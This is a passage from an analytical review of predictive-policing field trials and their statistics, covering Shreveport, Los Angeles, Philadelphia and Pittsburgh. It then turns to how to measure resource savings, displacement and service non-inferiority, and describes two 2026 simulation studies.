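Shreveport's police ran their trial from June to December 2012. They matched six of the city's 13 districts by crime level and randomly chose three to use the forecast. Officers in both groups worked overtime against property crime. Those in the treatment districts patrolled the cells that the model flagged, while those in the control districts went where property crimes had recently clustered. The control districts could also call on a citywide response unit, which the treatment districts could not use during the trial.

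Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per treatment district and 24 per control district compared with the same seven months of 2011. RAND found that the difference of 16 crimes, or roughly 5%, was not statistically significant. The standard error of that difference was 54 crimes, so the result is compatible with anything from about 120 fewer crimes per district to about 90 more.

The model also overestimated the risk in the cells it flagged. Each had a predicted chance of at least 40% of having a crime in a given month, but when the department tested the model on the second half of 2011, only 20% of them had one. The flagged cells still contained 48% of the targeted crimes.

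Mohler and colleagues ran a larger test of the same question in Los Angeles, randomizing days instead of districts. Each day, PredPol's model and a police analyst separately chose their boxes, and then a random draw decided which map the officers would get. The maps looked the same, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two kinds. Because the draw was made by day, the same officers worked in the same divisions under both maps, using the model's on 249 days and the analyst's on 261.

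The simplest test is to compare total crime on the two kinds of day, using counts from the published accuracy tables. Across the three divisions, there were 1,938 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles on the model's days and 2,065 on the analysts' days, or 7.8 and 7.9 per day. After adjusting for the number of days in each division, crime was about 1% lower on the model's days. The margin of error is about six percentage points either way, even if crimes occur independently, so the trial did not detect any advantage from giving officers the model's map.

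### What the 7.4% reduction in Los Angeles measures

The figure that Mohler and colleagues emphasise is a 7.4% reduction in crime. It comes from comparing days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less. For each kind of map, they fitted the line

crimes in a day = μ + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

where μ is the division's expected number of crimes with no patrol in the boxes, and β is the change in crime for each extra minute. The table multiplies β by 1,000.

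| | Change in crimes per 1,000 minutes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's map | −0.98 | 0.43 | −1.82 to −0.14 |
| Analyst's map | −0.47 | 0.51 | −1.47 to +0.54 |

At the average patrol time of 31 minutes per box per day, the model's slope implies 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4% of the 58 crimes expected without any patrol in the boxes. The analysts' slope implies a reduction of about 3.5% for the same patrol time but is not significantly different from zero.

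It would be easy to conclude that patrols worked with the model's map and failed with the analysts'. But that conclusion requires a test of the difference between the slopes. If we treat them as independent, which is reasonable because they come from different days, the test is

z = (0.978 − 0.466) / √(0.427² + 0.513²) = 0.77

A difference at least this large would occur about 44% of the time if the two maps were equally effective, so it falls short of the usual threshold for significance, a z of 1.96. The data are compatible with the model's map preventing anywhere from about eight more crimes per division per week than the analysts' map to three or four fewer.

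Even the 7.4% may not be an effect of patrol. The researchers randomized the maps but not the time officers spent in the boxes, and officers went there when they had time. On days with many burglaries, officers have more reports to take and less time to patrol the boxes. Days with more crime would then have less patrol in the boxes, even if patrols prevented nothing.

Even a small effect of this kind could produce a slope as steep as the model's. Patrol time on the model's days had a standard deviation of 430 minutes. If daily crime counts vary about as much as chance alone would produce, it would be enough for each additional crime to reduce patrol time in the boxes by about 20 minutes. In two of the three divisions, officers also spent more time in the boxes as the trial went on, so a seasonal fall in crime could have produced a similar slope.

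Both problems should affect the two maps about equally. They cast doubt on the 7.4%, but the trial found no advantage for the model's map that they could explain. A clear advantage would have shown only that the model beat analysts whose maps were no more accurate than a 7-day count.

### An early fall in one Shreveport command

Part of the Shreveport trial looked much more promising. In the first four months, property crime in the two treatment districts under Command 1 fell by an average of 35% compared with their matched control districts. The third treatment district, under Command 2, had no significant change. Command 1's result remained significant after RAND corrected for having run 18 tests.

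All three districts used the same forecasting model, so the model alone cannot explain the difference. Command 1 put two officers in each of two cars, kept them off routine calls and gave them their own sergeant. These officers stopped people for minor offences or suspicious behaviour, asked about local property crime, and interviewed neighbours after a burglary or theft. Command 2 put one officer in each car, and those officers answered calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy.

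Command 1 also patrolled more, with 4,062 hours in its two districts compared with 1,172 in Command 2's one district. But in the monthly figures, more patrol did not consistently go with less crime. The table compares the yearly change in property crime in Command 1's districts with the change in their control districts.

| 2012 | June | July | Aug | Sept | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
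| Patrol hours in Command 1 | 906 | 886 | 883 | 364 | 367 | 394 | 263 |
| Difference in crimes per district | −18.5 | −26.5 | −21.5 | −27.0 | −11.0 | +20.0 | +30.5 |

Patrol hours fell by almost 60% in September, yet that was the month when crime in the test districts compared most favorably with crime in the control districts. In November, officers worked slightly more hours than in September, but the test districts compared unfavorably. Part of that reversal may have occurred because the control districts greatly increased their own operations in November and December, largely to prevent thefts of holiday presents.

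RAND suggests that the benefits of the summer patrols may have lasted into the autumn, or that the daily maps of recent incidents helped. Chance is another possibility. The researchers chose the four-month window partly based on how patrol hours and crime had moved together, which makes a significant result in that window less convincing. The gap in crime between the treatment and control districts had also grown this large several times in the five years before the trial. Command 1's tactics deserve another test, but the early drop in crime is weak evidence that its forecast was better than an ordinary map.

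### Extra patrol in Philadelphia

In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues gave HunchLab's forecasts to 15 districts and withheld them from five control districts. The trial varied what officers did with the forecasts:

- In five "awareness" districts, officers heard at roll call which cells the software had flagged and gave them attention when they could.
- Five districts did the same and also assigned a marked police car to the flagged cells.
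- Five districts assigned an unmarked car, often with officers in plain clothes.

The property-crime phase covered the day shift in the summer of 2015. The researchers then randomly assigned the districts again for the violent-crime phase, which covered the hours from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. the following winter. The results include both the flagged cells and the ring of cells around them.

| Compared with control districts | Property crime | 95% interval | Violent crime |
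|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | +11% | −57% to +175% | +56% |
| Marked car | −31% | −73% to +78% | +24% |
| Unmarked car | +13% | −57% to +184% | +4% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The paper gives a p-value of 0.21 for the marked car's effect on property crime and labels it two-tailed, meaning it allows for an effect in either direction. But the estimate and its spread imply that 0.21 is one-tailed and that the two-tailed value would be about 0.4.

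The percentages look large because there were few crimes. During the property-crime phase, the corresponding areas of the five control districts had 68 property crimes in total. On his project page, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, Ratcliffe estimates that the marked car prevented about three crimes per district over three months. During the violent-crime phase, the control areas had 24 violent crimes, so a 56% increase amounts to about 13 crimes across five districts. Ratcliffe and colleagues could find no theoretical explanation for the increases, but chance is enough to explain them.

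The project page also estimates that a marked car working eight hours a day in each of 21 districts would prevent 256 property crimes a year. That is about 240 hours of patrol for each crime prevented, usually with two officers in the car. The estimate is based on the 31% figure and is no more reliable than that figure.

The awareness districts were the closest test of a forecast without a dedicated car. Officers there knew where the flagged cells were, but there was no sign that property crime fell. If the marked car did reduce crime, the visible patrol probably mattered more than the map alone. No district sent a marked car to cells chosen from an ordinary crime map, so the trial cannot show whether HunchLab's choice of cells made the patrols more effective.

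Officers also suspected that residents had learned to recognise the unmarked cars, which kept circling the same few blocks. If so, the comparison between marked and unmarked cars was less clear-cut than the researchers had planned.

### Weekly switching in Pittsburgh

The Pittsburgh trial handled differences between districts better. Fitzpatrick and colleagues used a crossover design, in which areas take turns receiving the treatment. They split each of the city's six police zones into halves with similar size and amounts of past violence. They randomly chose which half of each zone would receive patrols first, then switched the patrols to the other half every week.

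The models chose 36 hot spots in each half, but the police received only the list for the half whose turn it was. Over 52 weeks, this gave 1,872 weekly observations of hot spots that officers were given to patrol and 1,872 of hot spots withheld from them.

The hot spots on the police list had 25.3% fewer serious violent crimes than the hidden ones. The published percentages and differences imply 71 crimes in the patrolled group and 95 in the hidden group. If crimes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% fewer crimes to 2% more, so the simple comparison is just short of statistical significance.

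Fitzpatrick and colleagues report a significant reduction in crime, based mainly on regressions that relate crime to the number of patrols in each treated hot spot. These regressions make fuller use of the data, but the researchers did not randomize the number of patrols, because officers decided how often to visit each place.

The researchers checked whether officers had favoured quieter or more violent places by looking at 464 cells that had been in both groups at different times. They found no correlation between how often officers patrolled a cell when it was on their list and how much violence it had when it was hidden from them. This makes it less likely that such a preference biased the results, but violence in one part of a zone could still have kept officers too busy to patrol there that week.

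The Pittsburgh trial provides the best evidence that forecast-led patrols can reduce crime. The estimated reduction of 24 crimes was large for the patrolled hot spots but only 1.6% of the whole city's serious violence that year. There was also weak evidence that neighbouring cells benefited.

### Which hot spots and patrols accounted for the fall

Most of Pittsburgh's reduction occurred in the chronic hot spots picked by the 12-month moving average, rather than in the temporary ones picked by the neural network.

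| Serious violent crimes | Hidden hot spots | Patrolled hot spots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic, chosen by the moving average | 80 | 61 | −19 (−24%) |
| Temporary, chosen by the neural network | 15 | 10 | −5 (−33%) |

Of the total reduction of 24 crimes, 19 came from cells that an analyst could have chosen with a spreadsheet. The percentage reduction was larger in the temporary hot spots, but it is based on a difference of five crimes and could easily be due to chance.

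The police might have prevented slightly more violence by using the moving average for the whole list. On past data, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that the mixed list captured about 1.5 percentage points less of the city's serious violence than the moving average alone. That is about 22 crimes a year at the level of violence during the trial. If patrols would have prevented a quarter of them, using the mixed list led to five or six additional crimes a year. But it also sent patrols to far more neighbourhoods, which was one of the programme's aims.

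The regressions also showed a benefit from foot patrols but not from car patrols. In chronic hot spots, each foot patrol was associated with 0.0031 fewer serious violent crimes, or one fewer crime for about every 320 patrols. At the expected 15 minutes per patrol, 320 patrols take about 80 hours of walking. In temporary hot spots, there was one fewer crime for about every 400 patrols.

Officers could choose whether to walk or drive, and they may have walked more often on quiet shifts, when they had more time and there was less violence anyway. Foot patrols were also supposed to last three times as long as car patrols, and officers who walked left a marked car parked nearby. The trial therefore does not show that replacing a car patrol with a foot patrol of the same length would reduce crime.

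Earlier research gives some support to foot patrol, at least when officers patrol for many hours a day. In a separate Philadelphia experiment, which Mohler and colleagues describe, officers patrolled 60 hot spots on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and those hot spots had 23% fewer crimes than the control hot spots. The researchers had chosen all the hot spots using a weighted count of three years of past crimes, not a short-term forecast. In Dayton, Ohio, two hours of foot patrol per shift did not significantly reduce violent crime, according to a study that Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite.

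Officers in Pittsburgh made more than 24,000 visits to the listed hot spots but only four arrests during those visits or in the half hour afterwards, so the patrols did not work by taking offenders off the streets. Two of the arrests followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. Department policy told officers to talk to residents and avoid strict enforcement of minor offences, so the results may not apply to forces that use forecasts to plan stops and searches.

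### Two official ratings

The trials don't support the conclusion that PredPol worked and HunchLab didn't, although CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, calls the Los Angeles programme "Promising" and the Philadelphia one "Ineffective".

Mohler and colleagues calculated the 7.4% reduction relative to no patrol in the boxes. The Los Angeles page wrongly describes it as a reduction compared with patrols that used the analysts' maps. The page also calls the difference statistically significant, but the researchers tested whether each map's slope differed from zero, not whether the slopes differed from each other.

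The CrimeSolutions page on the Philadelphia trial reports that marked cars reduced property crime by a statistically significant 46%, but the paper gives 31% for the hours when the cars were on patrol. The 46% appears to be the paper's estimate for the eight hours after the patrol shift ended. Ratcliffe and colleagues looked at that period to see whether crime had moved to later in the day, and found no significant change.

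The page also describes the increases in violent crime of 56% in awareness districts and 24% in marked-car districts as significant, but the paper reports both as non-significant. "Inconclusive" would be a better label than "Ineffective", because the intervals include both a large benefit and a large increase in crime.

The same website rates hot spots policing in general as "Effective" at reducing overall crime, which makes it more plausible that Pittsburgh's patrols prevented violence. But police can do hot spots policing with an ordinary crime map, so the rating is not evidence that they need a forecast.

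### How far officers followed the forecasts

The trials tested patrols as officers carried them out, and these often differed from what was planned. This is useful to a police chief because the same problems are likely to occur elsewhere. It also makes disappointing results harder to interpret, because a good forecast cannot prevent crime if few officers act on it.

Pittsburgh came closest to its target, delivering 35.5 of the planned 45 minutes of patrol per hot spot each day. The department had spent most of 2017 preparing. It piloted the programme in one zone, extended it to the other five, and let patrol numbers build up before the trial began.

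In Los Angeles, the time spent in the boxes varied widely between patrol units. In Southwest Division, some units spent almost 10,000 minutes there over the trial, while others spent fewer than 1,000. This did not bias the comparison between the maps much, because each unit split its time about equally between the model's boxes and the analysts'. Across all three divisions, officers spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the model's boxes and 552 in the analysts', a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

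Philadelphia's dedicated cars were supposed to stay in or near the flagged cells for the whole eight-hour shift, except when helping colleagues. Observers found that at least half of the cars were patrolling there for only about three and a half hours of a property-crime shift, and slightly longer during a violent-crime shift. Some officers made an arrest and had no one to replace them, and some cars broke down.

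In a companion study summarised on the *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* page, some officers complained that the software's forecasts were inaccurate or slow to respond to events, and conflicted with what they knew from experience. They also worried that staying in the flagged cells would keep them from helping colleagues. Others thought the forecasts had added to their knowledge of the area.

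Shreveport had the most trouble maintaining its patrols. Overtime fell after the summer and stayed low, averaging about 400 hours a month in the last four months, down 66% from about 1,200 in the first three. In Command 2, too few of the available cars had air conditioning for the Louisiana summer. Some officers felt that driving to another hot spot to ask questions wasted time and fuel. Field interviews fell from 274 in July to 32 in October.

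The monthly meetings at which Shreveport's commanders were supposed to agree on tactics never took place. Even in Command 1, the lieutenant and the crime analyst considered recent incidents alongside the forecast and avoided places that officers had just visited, so officers did not simply patrol the highest-ranked cells. This was probably sensible policing, but it made the treatment more like the ordinary crime mapping in the control districts.

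The treatment districts sent overtime patrols to flagged cells throughout the trial, and RAND judged that the police had followed the forecasting part of the plan closely. The main failure came after officers received the map. A force that adopts a forecast should therefore expect to put at least as much effort into organising patrols as into choosing software.

### European pilots and newer models

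Police in several European countries have also tried predictive software, but the evidence of its effect on crime is less clear than in the American trials. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, police tested PRECOBS, commercial software that forecasts residential burglary. When a burglary triggers an alarm, the software forecasts a higher risk of more burglaries in particular areas. The pilot covered Stuttgart, Karlsruhe, Pforzheim and three more rural districts.

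Gerstner (2019) concluded in *Predictive Policing* that the software could identify higher-risk areas to some extent, but that its effect on crime was moderate. Police officers were divided over whether to use it. Burglary in the state had risen sharply for several years before the pilot, and burglary often declines after an unusual peak even without a new policing programme, so any later fall is difficult to attribute to the software.

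*Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* (Gerstner and Dohse, 2022) evaluated another pilot that the police ran in 2017 and 2018. The report is dated December 2022, so a police force that wanted to see the evaluation before renewing its software contract would have had to wait four years after the pilot ended.

The Dutch justice minister gave no estimate of how much crime the Crime Anticipation System had prevented when he explained its end. The police were using the system nationwide, so they no longer had similar teams without it for comparison.

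Police in Milan used KeyCrime against robberies of shops and other businesses. It links robberies that the same offenders seem to have committed and uses the pattern to predict their next one. This can help the police catch a particular group of robbers, so even evidence that it works would not show whether patrolling high-risk places deters crime.

All four American trials ended before 2019, and the software has changed since then. The neural network and the Newark models described in the previous section date from 2025 and 2026, but researchers tested them against recorded crimes and did not send officers to the cells the models flagged.

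## Telling a resource saving from a redistribution

During the Pittsburgh trial, officers spent 7,744 hours patrolling the hot spots on their weekly lists, and those places had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than the hidden ones. That may have been a good use of the time, but officers patrolled during shifts the city was already paying for, so the programme did not reduce the police payroll. Calling it a saving would require evidence that the force could now provide the same service with fewer hours.

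Suppose a force pays for 100,000 patrol hours a year and starts using a forecast. If it can provide the same service with 98,000 hours and stops paying for the other 2,000, it has made a cashable saving. If it still pays for all 100,000 but can move 2,000 of them to burglary investigations without making patrol worse, it has released capacity. If all the hours stay on patrol and total crime falls, it has prevented more crime with the same hours. If officers spend 2,000 hours in different places, and nobody can show that total crime has fallen or any other part of the service has improved, the force has redistributed its patrols.

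A force can also cut its service by paying for 98,000 hours and letting callers wait longer. Its accounts will look the same as those of a force with a cashable saving.

The table shows how each outcome should affect a force, compared with what would have happened without the forecast.

| | Paid hours | Overtime | Response times | Unanswered calls | Crime where patrol increases | Crime where patrol decreases |
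|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashable saving | Fall | No rise | No worse | No more | No rise | No rise |
| Released capacity | Same | No rise | No worse | No more | No rise | No rise |
| More crime prevented from the same hours | Same | No rise | No worse | No more | Falls | Rises by less, if at all |
| Redistribution | Same | Same | Better in some places, worse in others | About the same in total | May fall | May rise by as much |
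| Service cut presented as a saving | Fall | Falls, or rises to fill gaps | Longer | More | Few such places | Likely to rise |

Measuring crime only where patrols increased cannot distinguish prevention from redistribution, because crime may fall there either way. Payroll figures don't distinguish released capacity from redistribution either. A force that has released 2,000 hours should be able to show what officers did with them.

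HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025) has similar categories. It applies to central government and its agencies, not local police forces, but its rules are useful for judging police claims. A "cash releasing" saving reduces spending, while a "non-cash releasing" one produces more for the same money. Spending less to achieve less does not count as efficiency. Moving money can count if it buys more of the same outcome, as when a health department prevents a disease by vaccination instead of treating it, but not if the money goes to a wholly different goal. By this standard, moving patrols from streets with few robberies to streets with many could be efficient if robbery falls overall, while moving them from robbery to shoplifting would be a change of priorities.

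### Turning freed hours into money

Saving small amounts of officers' time rarely lets a force cut its pay bill. Half an hour saved on each of 4,000 shifts adds up to 2,000 hours, roughly one officer's paid year, but the force still has to staff every shift. In the earlier example with eight patrol cars, a 10% fall in workload shortened queues but did not free a car.

Government policy can also prevent a force from turning saved officer time into a budget saving. The National Audit Office's *Police productivity* (2025), a review by the UK's public spending watchdog, found that the government's focus on maintaining officer numbers leaves forces in England and Wales less room to decide how they use resources. Officers' terms of employment also make forces more likely to cut civilian staff when they need savings. To stay within their budgets, forces have left many posts vacant and used more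 officers in civilian roles. If a force dismisses an analyst and gives the work to a constable, it spends less on pay but loses patrol time.

Officials often convert hours that might become available into numbers of officers. *Improving productivity could create equivalent of 30,000 more police officers and staff* (Jacques, 2024) reported that the Policing Productivity Review had found up to 60 million hours that police could free up over five years. The review covered police work in general, not crime forecasting. Dividing 60 million hours by 30,000 people gives 2,000 hours each, about one year of full-time work. If the 60 million is the total for all five years, as the wording suggests, it equals the work of about 6,000 people throughout the period, not 30,000. Police had not yet freed any of these hours. A year later, the National Audit Office found limited progress towards the 38 million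 hours that the same review had identified in 2023.

Savings reported as achieved can be hard to trace too. The Home Office reported £220 million of police efficiency savings between 2020–21 and 2024–25, but could give the auditors details for only £25 million, all from the first year. It did not know whether those savings had lasted. HM Treasury counts a cash saving as fully realised only when actual spending reflects it. The saving must also recur every year at the same or a higher level, so delaying a purchase until the next financial year does not qualify.

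The force must then subtract the cost of achieving the saving. According to the National Audit Office, one police transformation programme that began in 2015 cost £373 million and had saved £112 million by 2019–20. Its savings were then still £261 million less than its cost.

The costs of a forecast include software, training and the time analysts spend preparing maps. If a force needs a new mapping system anyway, HM Treasury's method would count only the extra cost of a version that includes forecasting. The *Government Efficiency Framework (GEF) Summary, key definitions and criteria guide* (2025) also requires departments to subtract "disbenefits", meaning harm caused by the change. A force that saves patrol hours by leaving ambulance crews to wait with distressed people has moved a cost to the health service.

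### What to measure and how people can game it

The National Audit Office (NAO) found that the Home Office still had no agreed definition of police productivity or standard way to measure it, although the NAO had raised the lack of data in 2015 and 2018. A force that wants to test a forecast should therefore choose its own measures before it starts. The table lists six measures and some ways to make the results look better than they are.

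| Measure | How someone could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid hours, including overtime | Cut regular shifts and borrow officers from another unit | Count paid hours across the whole force |
| Analyst and software costs | Charge them to a grant or the IT budget | Include them whoever pays |
| GPS patrol time | Park in a flagged cell to do paperwork | Compare a sample of visits with activity logs |
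| Response-time percentiles | Downgrade urgent calls, or start the clock late | Fix the grading rules and time every call from when it reaches the control room |
| Backlog | Close calls without sending anyone | Count calls closed without a visit, and repeat calls |
| Patrol hours per prevented crime | Pick the best months, or leave out travel time | Fix the period, area and comparator beforehand |

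An evaluation needs to count patrol hours in the district where officers worked them. In Shreveport, Districts A and B ran joint patrols, but the police assigned most of the overtime to District A for accounting purposes. The records therefore show 3,756 hours in District A and 306 in District B. An analyst who took these figures at face value would conclude that District B needed about one-twelfth of the patrol time to get similar results. RAND also lacked separate records of the hours worked before the trial by the citywide response unit and by officers on overtime. It therefore could not check its cost comparison's assumption that the treatment and control districts would normally have used the same hours.

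Police forces should report response times as percentiles because an average can hide very long waits. Suppose police reach 90% of urgent callers in 8 minutes and the rest in 20. After a change in patrols, they reach 90% in 7 minutes and the rest in 29. The average is 9.2 minutes both times, but the median falls by one minute and the 95th percentile rises by nine. A force should calculate both percentiles for each district, since callers in places that lost patrols may account for most of the long waits.

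Patrol hours per prevented crime is the most useful of these figures for comparing ways to deploy officers, but it is also the easiest to report with false precision. In Pittsburgh, dividing 7,744 hours by 24 crimes gives about 323 hours per crime. But officers also visited the hidden hot spots, about 15% as often as the listed ones. If those visits were equally long, the extra patrol was closer to 6,600 hours, or about 275 hours per prevented crime.

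The number of prevented crimes is much less certain than the hours. The simple comparison in the Pittsburgh trial was consistent with anything from about 43 fewer crimes to two more. The largest reduction would mean patrols prevented one crime for every 180 hours. If crime instead rose by two, patrols prevented none, and a figure for hours per prevented crime would be meaningless.

### Testing for "the same service with fewer hours"

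Claiming either kind of saving requires showing that the service did not get worse. People often cite the lack of a statistically significant difference as evidence, but a small enough trial will seldom detect even a severe decline in service.

A non-inferiority test requires stronger evidence. Medical researchers use it to compare a cheaper or simpler treatment with the standard one. Before the trial, the police force sets a margin, which is the largest worsening it would accept. Afterwards, it calculates a 95% confidence interval for the change. The service passes only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

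Suppose a force cuts patrol hours by 2% and will accept an increase of up to 60 seconds in its 95th-percentile response time. The table gives three possible results.

| Estimated increase | 95% interval | Significantly slower? | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | −40 to +80 seconds | No | No |
| 20 seconds | −10 to +50 seconds | No | Yes |
| 35 seconds | +15 to +55 seconds | Yes | Yes |

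In the top row, the increase in response time is not statistically significant, but it could be as large as 80 seconds. More data could narrow the interval enough to pass the test, as in the middle row. In the bottom row, responses have clearly slowed, but by less than the margin the force had said it would accept. The force should report both the slowdown and the margin, so that the public can decide whether the margin was reasonable.

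The margin must be smaller than the benefit of the patrols the force wants to cut. Pittsburgh's hot spot patrols prevented only an estimated 1.6% of the city's serious violence, so if the police allowed a 5% rise in citywide violence, they could abolish the patrols altogether and still be within the margin. They would need to measure crime within the hot spots and set a margin well below the 25% reduction the patrols seemed to achieve there.

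The test also needs a large number of crimes. Suppose a force reduces patrol hours in half of its area and compares crime there with the other half. With a 5% margin, it would need about 6,600 crimes in each half to have an 80% chance of passing, even if the reduction did no harm and crimes occurred independently. With a 10% margin, it would need about 1,700. Pittsburgh had 1,461 serious violent crimes in the trial year, so a citywide test with a 5% margin would take about nine years. A test using property crimes or calls for service would take less time.

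The non-significant result of the Shreveport trial does not show that its programme, PILOT, failed to reduce property crime. With three districts in each group, RAND estimated that crime would have had to fall by about 30% in the treatment districts for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed was about 8%. RAND acknowledged this low power, but also described the result as "meaning that PILOT did not reduce property crime". The trial also could not establish that crime was no worse. The treatment districts had about 318 property crimes each during the trial, so a 5% margin would be 16 crimes per district, but the 95% interval extended to about 90 more.

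A force should set a margin for each important part of the service, including response times, backlog and crime, and pass the test for every one. Otherwise it could make up the missing hours by neglecting a part it did not test.

### Measuring displacement and spillover

Analysts often summarise displacement and spillover with the weighted displacement quotient, which the criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson published in 2003. It compares a target area that receives extra patrol with a surrounding buffer and a separate control area:

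WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A, B and C are the numbers of crimes in the target, buffer and control areas. The subscript 0 means before the patrols, and 1 means during them. Dividing by C adjusts for changes in crime that affect the whole city.

Suppose target crime falls from 100 to 80 while control crime stays at 500. If buffer crime rises from 100 to 110,

WDQ = (110/500 − 100/500) / (80/500 − 100/500) = 0.02 / −0.04 = −0.5

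Half of the reduction has moved next door, leaving a net fall of ten crimes. If buffer crime instead falls to 95,

WDQ = (95/500 − 100/500) / (80/500 − 100/500) = −0.01 / −0.04 = +0.25

The spillover benefit increases the reduction by a quarter, to 25 crimes. A quotient below −1 means the buffer gained more crimes than the target lost.

The quotient depends heavily on how crime changes in the control area. If control crime had risen from 500 to 550, a buffer that went from 100 to 110 would only have kept pace, and the quotient would be zero. An analyst should also check that target crime fell, because if crime rises in both the target and the buffer relative to the control area, the quotient is positive, which looks like a spillover benefit. If target crime barely changes, the divisor is close to zero, and a few chance crimes can produce a huge quotient.

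The difference between two independent counts of about 100 has a standard deviation of about 14, so even in the example, the buffer's count could easily go from 100 to 110, or to 95, by chance, without any displacement or spillover. Published quotients therefore need confidence intervals too.

Pittsburgh offers some evidence of spillover. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found 8.6% fewer serious violent crimes in cells next to patrolled hot spots than in cells next to hidden ones. The associated regression gave a p-value of 0.082, which is not significant at the usual 5% level, so the data are also compatible with no spillover. The regression estimated 0.0014 fewer crimes per neighbouring cell per week. Each hot spot has at most eight neighbours, which gives about 15,000 weekly observations over the year, so the estimate amounts to about 21 fewer crimes. If the effect is real, it nearly doubles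 the 24 crimes prevented inside the hot spots.

The researchers found no significant change in cells further away, but they could hardly have detected one. The patrolled halves of the city provided roughly 170,000 weekly observations of such cells. If all 24 prevented crimes had moved there, crime would have risen by about 0.00014 incidents per cell per week, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

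Earlier research mostly found that the benefits of hot spot policing spill over into nearby areas rather than displacing crime there, according to RAND, which cites a 2011 review of 44 initiatives by Bowers and colleagues. But reviews can only combine what the original studies measured, which is usually crime in a ring around the patrolled area. They provide much less evidence about offenders who travel further or switch to another kind of crime.

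A much larger experiment in Bogotá found less favourable results. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), Blattman, Green and colleagues randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to receive doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither for eight months in 2016. The direct effects on crime were modest and uncertain, and crime, especially property crime, seemed to move to nearby streets. The confidence intervals ruled out a fall in total crime of more than about 2% to 3%, although homicide and rape may have fallen by about 5% across the city. The experiment did not test a weekly forecast, but it is a strong reason not to assume that preventing crime on a patrolled street lowers the city's total.

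Displacement can also distort a trial's main result if crime moves into the comparison area. Shreveport's trial districts were all next to one another. If ten crimes had moved from a treatment district to a control district, the gap between them would have changed by 20, even though total crime stayed the same. If the treatment's benefit had instead spread into a control district, the trial would have understated it.

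### What happened where patrol decreased

Crime may rise in an area because officers stopped going there, even if no offender has moved. Even a careful study of displacement can miss this more basic problem. Most evaluations do, because they define their areas by distance from the patrolled places rather than by how much patrol each area lost.

Pittsburgh officers were already making proactive patrols before the trial, guided by experience and recent crimes. During the trial, they spent thousands of hours patrolling places on a weekly list, so they probably visited some other places less. Fitzpatrick and colleagues compared the half of each zone where these patrols were operating with the other half. If the programme drew officers away from streets not on the list equally in both halves, any harm there would cancel out in the comparison.

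If officers took time from the hidden hot spots, crime might have risen there, and part of the 24-crime difference would be that increase instead of a benefit of the patrols. Patrol counts from before the programme would show whether the roughly two visits a week these places received were normal.

A police force can use GPS data to check whether a forecast saved resources or only redistributed them. It records the patrol minutes in every cell for several months before the forecast starts, then sorts the cells by whether they gained patrol time, lost it or stayed about the same after the start. It then compares changes in crime and response times across the three groups.

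A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, though. Cells tend to join a patrol list after an unusually bad period and leave it after an unusually quiet one, so their crime would often move back toward its usual level even if patrols stayed the same. The force can correct for this by running the same forecast in comparison districts without changing patrols there. It can then compare cells that lost patrols with similar cells in those districts that would have dropped off the list but kept their normal patrols.

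A small rise in crime over a large area can cancel the gain from extra patrols. In the earlier example of a city with 10,000 cells, the 50 chronic hot spots together had 13 crimes a week and the other cells had 187. If extra patrols cut crime in the hot spots by 20%, they prevent 2.6 crimes a week. A rise of 1.4% everywhere else would offset that, and chance alone would produce a year-to-year change that large about a third of the time. The force is therefore more likely to detect harm if it checks the cells that lost the most patrol instead of the whole rest of the city.

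### Two simulations with a fixed number of officers

Computer simulations can track every officer and crime, which field trials cannot. Two simulations from 2026 keep the number of officers fixed, so any change comes from where the officers go. Their results depend on their assumptions and are not evidence of what patrols achieve in a real city.

Hao, Mily and colleagues (2026), in *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response*, simulated burglars who drift towards attractive houses and police who drift towards recent burglaries. Each burglary temporarily makes the house and its neighbours more attractive to burglars, while police presence makes a burglary less likely. The police act on an out-of-date picture of crime, H, which follows the true burglary rate, S, according to

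dH/dt = (S − H) / τ

where τ is the delay. With a short delay of 0.5 time units, burglary settled at a steady level throughout the simulated area. With a delay of 5, the police kept suppressing hot spots too late to stop new ones from forming elsewhere, and burglary rose and fell in cycles. With a delay of 50, patrols had little connection with current crime, and the hot spots moved erratically.

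One time unit is how long the after-effect of a burglary typically lasts. If that is ten days, as in the earlier illustration of PredPol's model, the three delays are 5 days, 50 days and 500 days. A weekly forecast would be much closer to the 5-day delay than to the other two, if crime reports reach the analysts promptly.

Hao and colleagues then compared three ways to deploy the same number of officers.

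| Deployment | Average burglary rate (model units) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the hot spots of one moment | 1.2 |
| Following crime with a delay of 5 | 1.03 |
| Perfectly placed at every moment | 0.92 |

Patrols that followed crime with a delay led to about 14% less burglary than fixed patrols, with no extra officers. In a real city, that would mean preventing more crime with the same hours. But the simulation favours mobile patrols. All houses start equally attractive, so no place is a lasting hot spot like the railway station in the earlier example. Burglars can also move freely to neighbouring houses, which makes displacement likely from the start. Fixed patrols would probably do much better in a city with chronic hot spots than they did in this simulation.

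The researchers conclude that timely data matter more than police density for keeping the burglary rate stable. But a stable rate can still be high, and in their runs, more police reduced the average rate even when it continued to fluctuate.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate where different systems would send officers. The simulation placed 40 or 400 officers each day for 300 days, starting in January 2019. It compared PredPol's model with kernel density maps that used either one month or about one year of crimes. Each day's detected crimes were added to the data for the next day's map, and in half of the scenarios reported crimes were added too.

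| | PredPol's model | One-month density map | One-year density map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which patrols became more unequal between neighbourhoods | 100% | 75% | 37.5% |

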